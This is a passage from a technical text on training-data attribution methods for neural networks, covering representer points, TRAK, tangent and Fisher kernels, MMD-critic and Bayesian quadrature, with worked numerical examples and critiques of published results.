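MAGIC uses the correct update rule by construction, but it can still fail on a long run. *MathaMAGICal* trained an 86-million-parameter language model from scratch on web text and arithmetic for 30,518 steps. During the backward pass, the metagradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step. Over the whole run, even 0.4 percent compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$, more than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent, and 45 percent of the attribution values were infinite or undefined. Limiting the metagradient's size removed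 the overflow, but the resulting LDS was about 0.2, not reliably better than chance. The test used only 12 subsets per seed, and limiting the metagradient alters the derivative, so the result doesn't show how well the exact values would have done.

Short stretches worked much better. Over four 100-step windows in a larger model, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99, while a plain inner product of gradients at one checkpoint scored close to zero. The LDS fell to −0.08 over one 400-step window in the smaller model, but that window also used smaller batches, so length may not be the only reason. There is no fixed limit on the number of steps, either. Ilyas and Engstrom's CIFAR-10 network trained for 600 steps at a high learning rate, with a recipe chosen to be smooth. But tracing a window can only attribute a prediction to the data inside it, and the model may have learned the relevant fact or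 skill long before.

Even within a window that passed the test, the ranking applied only to that run. When the researchers changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, correlations between rankings of the same blocks of text ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. The kind of text at the top and bottom of the rankings did carry over. Worked arithmetic examples were more than twice as common among the most helpful blocks as in the training data, and just as overrepresented among the most harmful, so their average value was near zero. Yet the model depended heavily on these examples as a group. When the researchers removed all of them from a later stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. The worked examples shared the test problems' format, which probably accounts for some of this difference.

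## Similarity measured by the trained model

Leave-one-out effects and their estimates concern what a model would have predicted after different training. Another way to attribute a prediction to training examples is to write the model's actual prediction as a sum with one term per example. Each term is the example's similarity to the test point, measured using the trained model, multiplied by a weight for that example. Support vector machines compute their predictions this way. Yeh and colleagues proved that a deep network's raw output has the same form if training penalised large weights in the last layer and ended where the gradient is zero.

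### Representer points

The proof treats everything below the last layer as a fixed feature extractor that turns an input $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$. The last layer multiplies these features by its weights $W$, so the raw output is $f(x) = W\phi(x)$. Let $L_i$ be the loss on training example $x_i$.

1. Training minimises the average loss plus $\lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$, known as an L2 penalty.
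2. Where the gradient with respect to $W$ is zero, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial f(x_i)}\phi(x_i)^\top + 2\lambda W = 0$.
3. Solving for the weights gives $W = \sum_i \alpha_i \phi(x_i)^\top$, with $\alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial f(x_i)}$.
4. Multiplying by the features of the test point gives

$$f(x_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, \phi(x_i)^\top \phi(x_t).$$

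Each term is an example's *representer value*, its share of the output. With the usual classification loss, the weight $\alpha_i$ for the class "deer" is proportional to $1-p$ if the example's label is "deer" and to $-p$ if it isn't, where $p$ is the probability of "deer" that the network assigns to the example. An example therefore has a large share only if it resembles the test point and the network fits it imperfectly.

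The last features of networks such as ResNet-50 are never negative, like pixel values, so the similarities between them are never negative either. As a result, every supporting example for "deer" has the label "deer" and every opposing example has some other label, regardless of what the network has learned, so a clean split by class is not evidence that the method works.

A model with one parameter shows what a share means. Fitting $y = wx$ to the points (1, 1) and (2, 3) by minimising the sum of squared errors plus $w^2$ gives $w = 7/6$, so the prediction at $x = 3$ is 3.5. With this penalty, each point's weight is its error, $1 - 7/6 = -1/6$ for the first and $3 - 7/3 = 2/3$ for the second. The points' shares of the prediction are $-\tfrac16 \cdot 1 \cdot 3 = -0.5$ and $\tfrac23 \cdot 2 \cdot 3 = 4$.

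| Training point | Share of the prediction | Prediction if trained without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.5 | 3.6 | +0.1 |
| (2, 3) | 4.0 | 1.5 | −2.0 |

The shares add up to exactly 3.5, but they overstate the effect of removing (1, 1) by a factor of five and the effect of removing (2, 3) by a factor of two. Removing one point also changes the other point's weight. Without (2, 3), the line no longer passes above (1, 1), and the share of (1, 1) goes from −0.5 to 1.5.

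The shares also depend heavily on the penalty. Reducing it to a tenth moves the prediction only to 4.1, but the shares become −11.2 and 15.3. Removing the first point would then change the prediction by +0.3, and removing the second would change it by −1.4. The shares correctly add up to one trained model's prediction, but they don't measure how removing a point would change it. With several features, a share can even imply the wrong direction of change, because the effect of a removal depends on the inverse Hessian, which the share leaves out.

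### Using all the layers

The simplest way to use a model's own similarity is to drop the weights and retrieve the training examples whose last-layer features are closest to the test point's, whatever their labels. But these features omit whatever an example taught the other layers. The *neural tangent kernel* includes it by using the gradient of the output with respect to every parameter as the feature list:

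$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top \nabla_\theta f(x').$$

When a small training step on one example changes the output there, it also changes the output at another input in proportion to $K$, the dot product of the output's parameter gradients at the two inputs. Take a network with two parameters, $f(x) = u \max(0, vx)$, at $u = 2$ and $v = 1$. Its gradient with respect to $(u, v)$ is $(1, 2)$ at $x = 1$ and $(3, 6)$ at $x = 3$, so the kernel is $3 + 12 = 15$, of which the last layer, $u$, contributes only 3.

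Near its trained parameters, a network's output is roughly linear in these gradients, so a kernel machine can approximate it. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* that kernel machines built on approximate tangent kernels are effective substitutes for the network. They approximated the kernel because the full version takes so much computation.

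### TRAK

Park and colleagues turned the tangent kernel into a practical attribution method, TRAK, which works as follows:

1. Take $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ as the behaviour, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, and replace it with its linear approximation around the trained parameters. The network is now a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients.
2. Multiply every gradient by a random matrix, which shrinks it from millions of entries to a few thousand. With high probability this roughly preserves inner products.
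3. Apply a standard leave-one-out approximation for logistic regression. If $g_i$ is the shrunken gradient of example $i$ and $\Phi$ is the matrix of all of them, the attribution value is $g_t^\top (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1} g_i \,(1-p_i)$.
4. Repeat this for several networks, each trained on a random half of the data, and average.
5. Set small values to zero and shrink the others slightly.

The formula is still a weight, $1-p_i$, times a similarity, but the inverse matrix in the middle makes the result an estimate of the effect of removing an example instead of a share. In the two-point example, the corresponding step divides the shares by the curvature, 6, which gives −0.08 and 0.67. Dividing again by the fraction of the curvature that remains without each point, 5/6 and 2/6, gives the exact leave-one-out effects, −0.1 and 2. TRAK skips this second division, which matters little when each example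 is one of thousands. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) uses the same simplified formula.

On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, TRAK's linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.499, and leaving out the inverse matrix reduced it to 0.056. Using last-layer features instead of full gradients lowered the LDS on the full CIFAR-10 from 0.413 to 0.120. TRAK needs far less computation than datamodels. It scored 0.271 on CIFAR-10 with 20 networks and 20 minutes of computation, while datamodels fitted to 5,000 networks scored 0.199.

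The averaging is essential, since a single network gave an LDS of only 0.096 on the two-class data. But averaging also means TRAK, like a datamodel, describes a class of models rather than the particular network that made the prediction.

Two experiments compared TRAK directly with similarity. In the first, Park and colleagues trained CLIP-style models, which learn to match images with captions. For each of 100 image–caption pairs, they removed 400 training examples, under half a percent of the data, and retrained. Removing the nearest neighbours in the model's own feature space lowered the match between image and caption by 0.11 on average, while removing TRAK's top examples lowered it by 0.36. For one test image, the nearest neighbour showed a polar bear, and TRAK marked it as an *opposing* example.

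The second experiment traced facts in a 300-million-parameter language model back to its training texts. A keyword search was much better than TRAK at finding texts that state a given fact. But removing TRAK's top texts for 50 facts cut the model's accuracy on those facts by 34 percent. Removing the keyword search's top texts cut it by 10 percent, and removing all the texts that benchmark annotators had marked as stating the facts cut it by 12 percent. Even the texts most similar in content to a fact are often not the ones the model learned it from.

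*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses the error from each step of TRAK. It finds that linearising the model can cause errors as large as the influence itself, and that the random projection adds more, so the exact ranking of examples isn't reliable. TRAK can still usually separate strongly influential examples from weakly influential ones.

The gap between a training example's influence on itself and its influence on unrelated test points disappears if the projection keeps too few dimensions. In a simulation with 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues found that the 5th percentile of self-influences was 1.66 times the 95th percentile of influences on unrelated test points. With TRAK, this ratio was 1.42 at 150 projected dimensions, but it fell to 0.42 at 20, where the two groups overlapped.

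Projecting millions of parameters to a few thousand dimensions is a far more severe reduction, yet Park and colleagues found that adding dimensions beyond some point lowered the LDS. They suspect that a small projection also suppresses noise. The theorems don't show whether this is right, because they cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples.

### One form for many methods

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, argue that every reasonable attribution value should be a weight times a kernel, $\alpha_i K(x_i, x_t)$, where the weight doesn't depend on the test point. They derive this form from five axioms:

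- *Self-explanation*: an example with no effect on its own prediction has no effect on any other.
- *Symmetric zero*: if one example has no effect on another, the reverse is also true, provided that both affect themselves.
- *Symmetric cycle*: around any loop of examples, the product of the values is the same in both directions.
- *Continuity*: a tiny change in the test point cannot cause a jump in the values.
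- *Irreducibility*: a condition on determinants, which makes $K$ a valid kernel.

A sixth axiom, *efficiency*, requires the values to add up to the model's output. It can hold exactly only if a kernel machine with the chosen kernel can reproduce the model. Otherwise, Tsai and colleagues use the closest fit.

The self-explanation axiom is a questionable requirement for explanations because real leave-one-out effects can violate it, which means it can rule out a genuine cause of a prediction. Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier has deer at positions −1 and 0 on a line and an antelope at 2. Removing the deer at 0 doesn't change the prediction at 0, because the other deer is next closest. But it changes the prediction at 0.9 from "deer" to "antelope".

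The theorem also doesn't determine whether the scores are shares or effects. In the two-point example, the exact leave-one-out effects are also a weight times a kernel value, with the kernel $xx'/6$ and weights of −0.2 and 2, but only the shares satisfy efficiency. The meaning of the scores therefore depends mostly on the kernel, which the user has to choose because the axioms don't specify it.

The common form is still useful for comparing methods because it lets one part vary at a time. Tsai and colleagues deleted up to 10 percent of the training data, starting with the examples each method ranked as most strongly opposing. They then retrained small convolutional networks and measured how much the output at the test point rose, with a larger rise indicating a better ranking.

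| Method | Weight from | Similarity from | CIFAR-10 | News texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representer points | slope of the loss after refitting | last-layer features | 1.65 | 0.86 |
| Influence functions | slope of the loss | gradients and inverse Hessian | 3.02 | 0.75 |
| TracIn | slope of the loss at each checkpoint | gradients at each checkpoint | 2.84 | 2.18 |
| New combination | slopes added up over training | gradients at the end | 3.26 | 2.56 |
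| Random choice | – | – | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Representer points beat random deletion but did worst on the images. Much of the improvement in the bottom method came from its weights, probably because the gradients at the end of training reflect little of what an example contributed earlier. Influence functions probably did poorly on the news texts because they used only the last layer there. These results concern groups of opposing examples, so they are indirect evidence about the few supporting examples a user would normally see.

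### The same examples for a whole class

Representer points have a more obvious defect, which is that they can select the same training examples for different test images. Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, applied them to four CIFAR-10 test images that a network had put in the same class. All four got the same top three training images, in the same order.

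The formula makes this likely. Suppose two training images of horses have weights of 5 and 1, and their similarities to a test image of a horse are 0.80 and 0.95. Their shares are 4 and 0.95. For a second test image with the similarities reversed, the shares are 4.75 and 0.80, so the first training image again has the larger share. A trained network gives images of one class similar features, and the differences between them are too small to offset large differences in weight. The list then shows what is typical of the class "horse" but nothing specific to this prediction.

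The remedy that Sui and colleagues propose, RPS-LJE, starts from the trained last layer $W$ and takes one small step uphill to nearby weights $W^*$. It then approximates the change in the gradient between the two with a straight line. Since the gradient at $W$ is about zero,

$$W \approx W^* - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H^{-1} \nabla L_i(W^*),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian for the last layer. Multiplying by $\phi(x_t)$ again splits the prediction among the training examples. Each gets an equal part, $W^*\phi(x_t)/n$, and an individual part that includes the inverse Hessian.

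The lists became specific to the test image, and they hardly changed with the size of the uphill step. But the equal part can't affect the ranking, and the individual part is what an influence function for the last layer would give for the raw output at $W^*$. For three randomly chosen test images, influence functions also listed 22 of the 24 training images that RPS-LJE selected. So RPS-LJE largely solves the problem by returning to an influence estimate, and it makes the same assumption that training has nearly converged.

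Sui and colleagues tested the variant by using it to search for wrong labels, where it was up to 3 percent better than the original. They didn't retrain the model to check individual explanations. Sarvmaili and colleagues consider the improvements from such variants limited.

### Explaining a refitted layer

The formula for representer points applies only to networks trained with the penalty until the gradient is zero, and many finished networks don't meet these conditions. For such networks, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer with the penalty, using the network's outputs on the training set as targets instead of the labels. Refitting took 7 seconds on CIFAR-10. Explaining a test point then took a tenth of a second, compared with more than four minutes for influence functions.

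Sui and colleagues object that the method then explains the refitted model rather than the original. They also found that the explanation depends on the strength of the penalty. For one test image, four penalty strengths produced four different lists of training images, and the list for the weakest penalty shared no images with the other three.

The refitted model can behave almost identically to the original. On CIFAR-10, the outputs that Yeh and colleagues rebuilt from the sum had a correlation of almost 1 with the actual outputs. But even two identical models can have different shares. Without a penalty, the best fit to (1, 1) and (2, 3) is $w = 1.4$. Refitting with the penalty to copy its outputs, 1.4 and 2.8, gives $w = 7/6$, the same as fitting the original points with the penalty. The prediction at $x = 3$ is again 3.5, but the shares are now 0.7 and 2.8 instead of −0.5 and 4, so the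 point (1, 1) now supports the prediction instead of opposing it.

Tsai and colleagues prove that many sets of weights produce the same function when the training examples' features are linearly dependent, as they must be if there are more examples than features. They choose the set that reflects the slope of the loss, which is sensible, but the slope depends on the targets used in fitting.

Yeh and colleagues used a refitted layer for all their animal photographs, including the mislabelled antelopes, so the labels "zebra" and "elephant" affected the calculation only through what the network had already learned from them. The explanation based on those labels may well be right, but the representer values can't establish it without retraining.

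Developers can avoid the problem by training with the penalty from the start and making sure the last layer converges. The sum is then exact for the model in use. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that the method could therefore count as intrinsic, meaning that interpretability is part of the model's design.

### Wrapper Boxes

*Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2024) trains a language model as usual, then replaces its last layer with a simple classifier that uses the features the model extracts from each training text. The classifier predicts the most common label among a set of training texts: those most similar to the input for nearest neighbours, those in the same leaf for a decision tree, or those in the same cluster for clustering (L-means). Showing every text in that set gives a complete account of how the classifier reached its decision.

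The cost in accuracy is small. With features from the model DeBERTa-large, whose own accuracy was 82.8 percent at detecting toxic statements and 91.8 percent at judging whether one sentence follows from another, the results were:

| Final classifier | Change in accuracy, toxicity | Change in accuracy, inference | Median removals to flip a decision, toxicity | Median removals, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
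| Nearest neighbours | +0.96% | −0.77% | 211 | 77.5 |
| Decision tree | −0.22% | +0.18% | 24 | 89 |
| Clustering | −0.53% | −0.84% | 6,377 | 140,523 |

The largest loss in accuracy across three language models was 2.8 percent, for clustering on the inference task. But on toxicity, the decision tree's recall fell by about 12 percent, so it missed more of the toxic statements.

Su and colleagues state that the explanation applies to the wrapper and not to the neural model, whose predictions can differ. If an organisation deploys the wrapper, its users get an exact explanation of the system that made decisions about them. If the original network still makes the decisions, the neighbours explain a different classifier whose predictions match the network's most of the time.

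The right-hand columns come from a test in which Su and colleagues looked for sets of training texts whose removal would reverse a decision. They always found such a set for nearest neighbours and clustering, but for the decision tree they found one in only 12 percent of toxicity cases and 3 percent of inference cases. With nearest neighbours, reversing a typical toxicity decision took 211 removals, because the next closest texts replace the removed ones and often have the same label. Removing any one of the cited examples may therefore leave the output unchanged, even though together they determine it.

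The features also stayed fixed throughout this test. The vote fully accounts for the step from features to label, but the language model learned from the same training texts how close to place a new text to each of them. The list of voters omits this influence.

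## Maximum mean discrepancy and the choice of representative examples

The attribution methods described so far score each training example separately, so the top five can be nearly identical. Choosing a good *set* requires a measure of how well a few points represent many. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which statisticians developed to compare two samples, is a kernel-based measure of this kind.

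### The largest difference in means

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, wanted to decide from samples whether two distributions $P$ and $Q$ differ, for instance to find out whether biologists can pool measurements of the same tissue from two laboratories. If the distributions are the same, any function $f$ has the same average under both. The MMD is the largest difference in averages that any function in some class $\mathcal{F}$ can produce:

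$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big( \mathbb{E}_P f(x) - \mathbb{E}_Q f(y) \big).$$

The class has to be limited, since doubling $f$ doubles the difference. With a kernel $k$ and its feature map $\phi$, the usual choice is the *unit ball*, which contains the functions $f(x) = \langle w, \phi(x) \rangle$ whose list of weights $w$ has length at most 1. The maximum then has a simple formula:

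1. The average of $f$ under $P$ is $\langle w, \mu_P \rangle$, where $\mu_P$ is the average feature list under $P$. The same holds for $Q$.
2. The difference in averages is therefore $\langle w, \mu_P - \mu_Q \rangle$. It is largest when $w$ points in the direction of $\mu_P - \mu_Q$, and it then equals the length of $\mu_P - \mu_Q$.
3. Squaring this length and replacing inner products of features with kernel values gives

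$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y) + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y'),$$

where $x, x'$ are independent draws from $P$ and $y, y'$ from $Q$. For two samples, averages over all pairs of points replace the expectations.

The kernel determines which differences the MMD can detect. The kernel $(1+ab)^2$ only has features up to $a^2$, so its MMD is zero for any two distributions with the same mean and variance. With the RBF kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

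The function that attains the maximum is called the *witness function*. Up to a constant factor, its value at a point $t$ is $\mathbb{E}\,k(x,t) - \mathbb{E}\,k(y,t)$, the average similarity of $t$ to $P$ minus its average similarity to $Q$. It is positive where $P$ has more probability and negative where $Q$ has more. Gretton and colleagues plotted it for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with equal means and variances. It was negative in the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher. *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* (Lloyd and Ghahramani, 2015) uses the witness function to find where a statistical model misrepresents its data most.

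Two finite samples almost never have an MMD of exactly zero, even if they come from the same distribution, so a test needs a threshold. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test for Functional Data* (2020) describes the usual way to set one. The test pools the two samples, shuffles them, splits them into two new samples of the original sizes and recomputes the MMD. After many repetitions, it rejects the hypothesis of equal distributions if the original MMD exceeds 95 percent of the shuffled ones.

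This test can't produce a significant result with very small samples. With three points in each sample, there are only 20 possible splits, and swapping the two samples leaves the MMD unchanged, so even the most extreme result has a probability of 2 in 20, or 10 percent. With four points in each sample, that probability is 2 in 70, or about 3 percent. Large samples take a long time to compute because the computing time grows with the square of the number of points. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) offers a faster version.

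### From a test to a selector

One can summarise a dataset by choosing a subset whose MMD from the full dataset is as small as possible. Trying every subset is rarely feasible, since there are more than eight trillion ways to choose 5 points from 1,000. A *greedy* search instead adds one point at a time, each time choosing the point that gives the smallest MMD.

Suppose the data are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 5, and the kernel is $\exp(-(x-y)^2)$. The first three points have pairwise similarities between 0.96 and 0.99, and their similarity to 5 is almost zero.

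| Candidate | Average similarity to the data | MMD² if chosen alone | MMD² if added to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.738 | 0.142 | 0.130 |
| 0.1 | 0.745 | 0.128 | – |
| 0.2 | 0.738 | 0.142 | 0.130 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 1.118 | 0.123 |

The search first picks 0.1, the point with the highest average similarity to the data. The same rule made the fish of length 4 the typical member of its training set. The search then picks 5, although it was by far the worst first choice. Another point from the cluster would add nothing new and would raise the MMD² from 0.128 to 0.130.

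Adding 5 lowers the MMD² by only 0.005 because the two chosen points count equally, so 5 gets half the weight although it makes up a quarter of the data. Adding a third point, from the cluster, reduces the weight of 5 to a third and lowers the MMD² to 0.016.

### MMD-critic

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, built this search into a method called MMD-critic. It maximises

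$$J(S) = \frac{2}{nm} \sum_{a \in D} \sum_{b \in S} k(a,b) - \frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{b \in S} \sum_{b' \in S} k(b,b'),$$

where $D$ contains the $n$ data points and $S$ the $m$ chosen ones. This is a constant minus the MMD² between $D$ and $S$. The first term rewards points that resemble the data, and the second penalises points that resemble each other. The chosen points are the *prototypes*.

Greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63 percent of the best possible $J$ if adding a point never lowers $J$ and the gains shrink as the set grows. Jitkrittum's (2017) slides on *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* list conditions on the kernel that guarantee both properties. If each point has a similarity of 1 to itself, the similarity between any two different points must be at most $1/(n^3+2n^2-2n-3)$, where $n$ is the number of points. For four points this limit is 1/85, and the similarities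 within the example's cluster are far above it. For 1,000 points the limit is about one in a billion. A narrow enough kernel would meet it, but all points would then be almost equally typical, and the choice of prototypes would mean little. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the kernels that make the selection informative, though greedy search may still work well with them.

Kim and colleagues argue that prototypes alone leave out too much, so MMD-critic also selects *criticisms*, points that the prototypes represent badly. It searches for points where the witness function between the data and the prototypes has a large absolute value. An extra term, the log determinant of the criticisms' kernel matrix, favours criticisms that differ from each other.

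A criticism isn't necessarily an outlier. If 0.1 is the only prototype in the example, the witness function is 0.250 at 5, where the data have a point and the prototypes have none. At 0 it is −0.252, because the single prototype gives the cluster more weight than the data do. The absolute value is slightly larger at 0, so the rule would choose 0 as the first criticism, even though it is right next to the prototype. Readers of a list of criticisms would need the sign of the witness function to know whether a point comes from a region with too few prototypes or too many.

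On ImageNet photographs of dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. Kim and colleagues also tested the prototypes on handwritten digits by giving each test digit the label of its nearest prototype. MMD-critic's error was similar to or lower than that of other prototype methods, and the method did particularly well with only a few prototypes.

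MMD-critic does not explain individual predictions. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) calls it a "before the model" method because it analyses only the distribution of the data. Kim and colleagues did bring a model into the kernel by describing the dog photographs with features from a trained network, but the prototypes would still be the same for every test point.

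Researchers can use prototypes to evaluate other explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) used MMD-critic to find the prototypes of a class, then measured how close human-made and computer-generated explanations were to those prototypes.

### The Fisher kernel

In *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels*, Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018) adapted this kind of selection to explain predictions. They used the trained model to measure similarity, and they matched the selected training examples to the test points instead of the training set.

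Their similarity is the *Fisher kernel*. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log probability that the model gives to example $i$, with respect to the model's parameters. The kernel is

$$k(i,j) = g_i^\top F^{-1} g_j,$$

where $F$, the *Fisher information matrix*, is the average of $g g^\top$. Two examples are similar if a small change in the parameters would improve or worsen the model's fit to both in the same way. The inverse of $F$ reduces the weight of directions in which gradients are usually large. Many users replace $F$ with the identity matrix, which gives the *practical* Fisher kernel. Khanna and colleagues kept the full version because dropping $F$ changed their method's performance considerably.

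Khanna and colleagues illustrated the Fisher kernel with 1,200 points in a square, a logistic regression that separates red points from green, and one green point as the reference. The 40 points nearest to the reference by an RBF kernel are its neighbours in the square. The Fisher kernel also takes into account the labels and each point's position relative to the decision boundary. For a point exactly on the boundary, logistic regression gives each class a probability of one half, so the gradient is half the input, up to sign, and not zero as Khanna and colleagues say. The gradient is close to zero for points that the model classifies correctly with near certainty.

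### Sequential Bayesian quadrature

The selection step comes from numerical integration. *Bayesian quadrature*, which Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026) survey in *Bayesian Quadrature*, estimates the average of a function from a few of its values. It treats the function as random and uses a kernel to describe how closely its values at two points are likely to agree. The estimate is a weighted sum of the observed values, and it comes with a variance that measures the remaining uncertainty.

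Huszár and Duvenaud (2012) proved in *Optimally-Weighted Herding is Bayesian Quadrature* that this variance equals the MMD² between the target distribution and the chosen points when the points have the best possible weights. *Sequential Bayesian quadrature* (SBQ) adds points one at a time to reduce the variance. It is the earlier greedy search with optimal weights instead of equal ones. In one of their illustrations, 8 weighted points matched the target as well as 20 points with equal weights.

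Weighting the examples solves the problem with the number 5. For the set containing 0.1 and 5, the best weights are 0.745 and 0.25, which reduce the MMD² from 0.123 to 0.00005. The best weights don't have to add up to 1, and some can be negative. ProtoDash, a successor to MMD-critic, also weights its prototypes but keeps the weights non-negative. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017) shows that allowing unequal weights removes the need for extra conditions on the kernel, but the resulting guarantee is weaker.

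Khanna and colleagues combine SBQ with the Fisher kernel as follows:

1. Compute the gradients of all training examples and of the test points to explain, and use them to build the kernel.
2. For each training example $i$, compute $z_i$, its average similarity to those test points.
3. For each example not yet chosen, add it provisionally to the chosen set $S$ and compute $z_S^\top K_{SS}^{-1} z_S$, where $K_{SS}$ holds the similarities within $S$. This is the amount by which $S$ lowers the MMD².
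4. Keep the example that gives the largest value, and repeat until the list is long enough.

The vector $z$ rewards closeness to the test points, while the inverse of $K_{SS}$ penalises examples that are similar to each other. Suppose training examples A and A′ each have a similarity of 0.8 to a single test point and 0.99 to each other. Example B has a similarity of 0.5 to the test point and 0 to A and A′, and every example has a similarity of 1 to itself. Choosing A first lowers the MMD² by 0.64. Adding A′ would then lower it by another 0.003, and adding B by 0.25, so the algorithm picks B even though A′ is closer to the test point. The resulting list avoids near-copies, but it can omit an example that affected the prediction as much as A did.

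For a single test point, the calculation is a linear regression that approximates the test point's gradient by a weighted sum of a few training gradients. Training further on the selected examples, with those weights, would therefore move the parameters in roughly the same direction as training on the test point. This describes how the trained model would respond to further training, but it doesn't establish what the model would have predicted if it had been trained without those examples.

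The greedy method is guaranteed to get close to the best possible set if it may pick more examples than that set contains. But near-copies weaken this guarantee badly. With a pair as similar as A and A′, it would take about 2,300 picks to guarantee coming within 10 percent of the best set of five. The standard algorithm also stores the similarity of every pair of training examples, which means 3.6 billion numbers for the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST. Khanna and colleagues suggest faster variants that sample the candidates or divide them among several machines.

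### Confused digits and flipped labels

In their first experiment, Khanna and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST. It classified 98.89 percent of the test 4s and 9s correctly. They used the algorithm to select 300 training digits as most responsible for the errors on the remaining 4s and 9s. Then they removed the first 50, 100, 200 or all 300 and retrained the network each time.

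Accuracy rose when up to 200 digits were removed and dropped at 300, probably because the longer list included useful digits. Removing as many digits at random generally lowered accuracy. The researchers also picked out by eye the 50 worst-written digits of the 300. Removing those helped about as much as removing the algorithm's first 100, but less than removing its first 200. So some of the digits that lowered the network's accuracy didn't look wrong to a person.

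The retraining provides causal evidence, but the effect is small in absolute terms. The test set has about 2,000 4s and 9s, so the network made only about 22 errors on them, and ordinary variation between training runs could change a few of those. The algorithm also chose the digits using errors on the same test set that was used to measure the improvement. That is fair for explaining those errors, but the gain in accuracy may not carry over to new digits. Since one list covered all the errors, the experiment can't show which training digits caused any particular one.

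The second experiment used the Enron spam data, with 4,137 training emails. Khanna and colleagues set aside 500 of these with correct labels and flipped the labels of a fifth of the rest, or about 727 emails. They trained a classifier, collected its errors on the 500 clean emails, and selected the training emails responsible for them. A simulated reviewer then checked the selected emails in order and corrected any wrong labels. This method found more of the flipped labels than ranking emails by their influence on their own loss, as Koh and Liang had done, and it led to higher test accuracy.

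The comparison is slightly uneven. All the methods included the clean emails in training, but only the new one used errors on them to guide the search. Some of its advantage may come from this extra information rather than from the Fisher kernel or SBQ. An influence function computed for the same errors would have been a better baseline.

### Are influence functions a special case?

Khanna and colleagues claim that their method reduces to Koh and Liang's influence functions when there is one test point, one selected example and the practical Fisher kernel, but their argument has several gaps. If the claim is correct, SBQ would extend influence functions to sets of examples in a principled way, without computing the Hessian.

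The first step is a proposition that the Hessian of the training loss can be computed from gradients alone if the loss is a negative log probability. The printed proof starts from the fact that the gradient is zero at the trained parameters, then differentiates both sides of that equation. This isn't valid because the equation holds only at that point. The derivative of the left side is the Hessian, so the step would make every Hessian zero. For the training set 1, 2, 3 and 10 in the influence function example, the gradient is $\theta - 4$, which is zero at $\theta = 4$, but its derivative is 1 everywhere.

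A correct version of the result needs stronger assumptions. For a single example with probability $p$, the Hessian of the loss is $g g^\top - \nabla^2 p / p$. If the examples follow the model's distribution, the second term averages to zero, so the average of $g g^\top$ over a large dataset approaches the Hessian. But Kunstner, Balles and Hennig argue in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) that these conditions are unlikely to hold in practice.

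The gap can be large. If the model is a normal distribution with variance 1, the Hessian is 1, but the average squared gradient for the four numbers is $(9+4+1+36)/4 = 12.5$. *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (2019) uses the same kind of model to show that more data would not close the gap unless the data really had a variance of 1.

When the Hessian differs from the average of $g g^\top$, an influence function and the Fisher kernel can rank training examples in opposite orders. Suppose a model has two parameters and the data vary ten times as much in one direction as in the other, so that the average of $g g^\top$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, while the Hessian is the identity. For a test gradient of $(1, 1)$, the influence function assigns the training gradients $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ values of 10 and 1, while the Fisher kernel assigns them 0.1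 and 1.

Part of the claim holds with a different choice of $F$. Kunstner and colleagues explain that if $F$ averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictions instead of the training labels, it equals the Gauss–Newton Hessian for the usual losses. With this $F$, the full Fisher kernel is an influence function in the form that most implementations compute. The practical kernel, for which Khanna and colleagues state their result, is still not an influence function because it is just the inner product of gradients. Li and colleagues found that the rankings this inner product produces are almost unrelated to those of influence functions.

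Even with the same kernel, the two methods can select different examples. Influence functions look for the largest inner product $k(i,t)$ with the test point $t$. Khanna and colleagues describe this as finding the training example *nearest* to the test point, but the squared distance is $k(t,t) - 2k(i,t) + k(i,i)$. The nearest example is sure to have the largest inner product only if all the training gradients are equally long. And what the SBQ algorithm maximises when it selects one example is neither of these, but $k(i,t)^2 / k(i,i)$. Take a test gradient of $(1, 0)$, with the identity as the matrix:

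| Training gradient | Inner product | Squared distance | SBQ objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | 1 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 13 | 0.50 |
| (−2, 0) | −2 | 9 | 1.00 |

The largest inner product selects the second example, the smallest distance selects the first, and SBQ selects the third. The third is an opposing example because its gradient points directly away from the test gradient. SBQ squares the inner product, which removes the sign, so it treats strong supporting and strong opposing examples alike. The example's weight, here −0.5, still has the sign, but the published algorithm returns only the list of examples. Anyone using SBQ for explanation should also report the weights.

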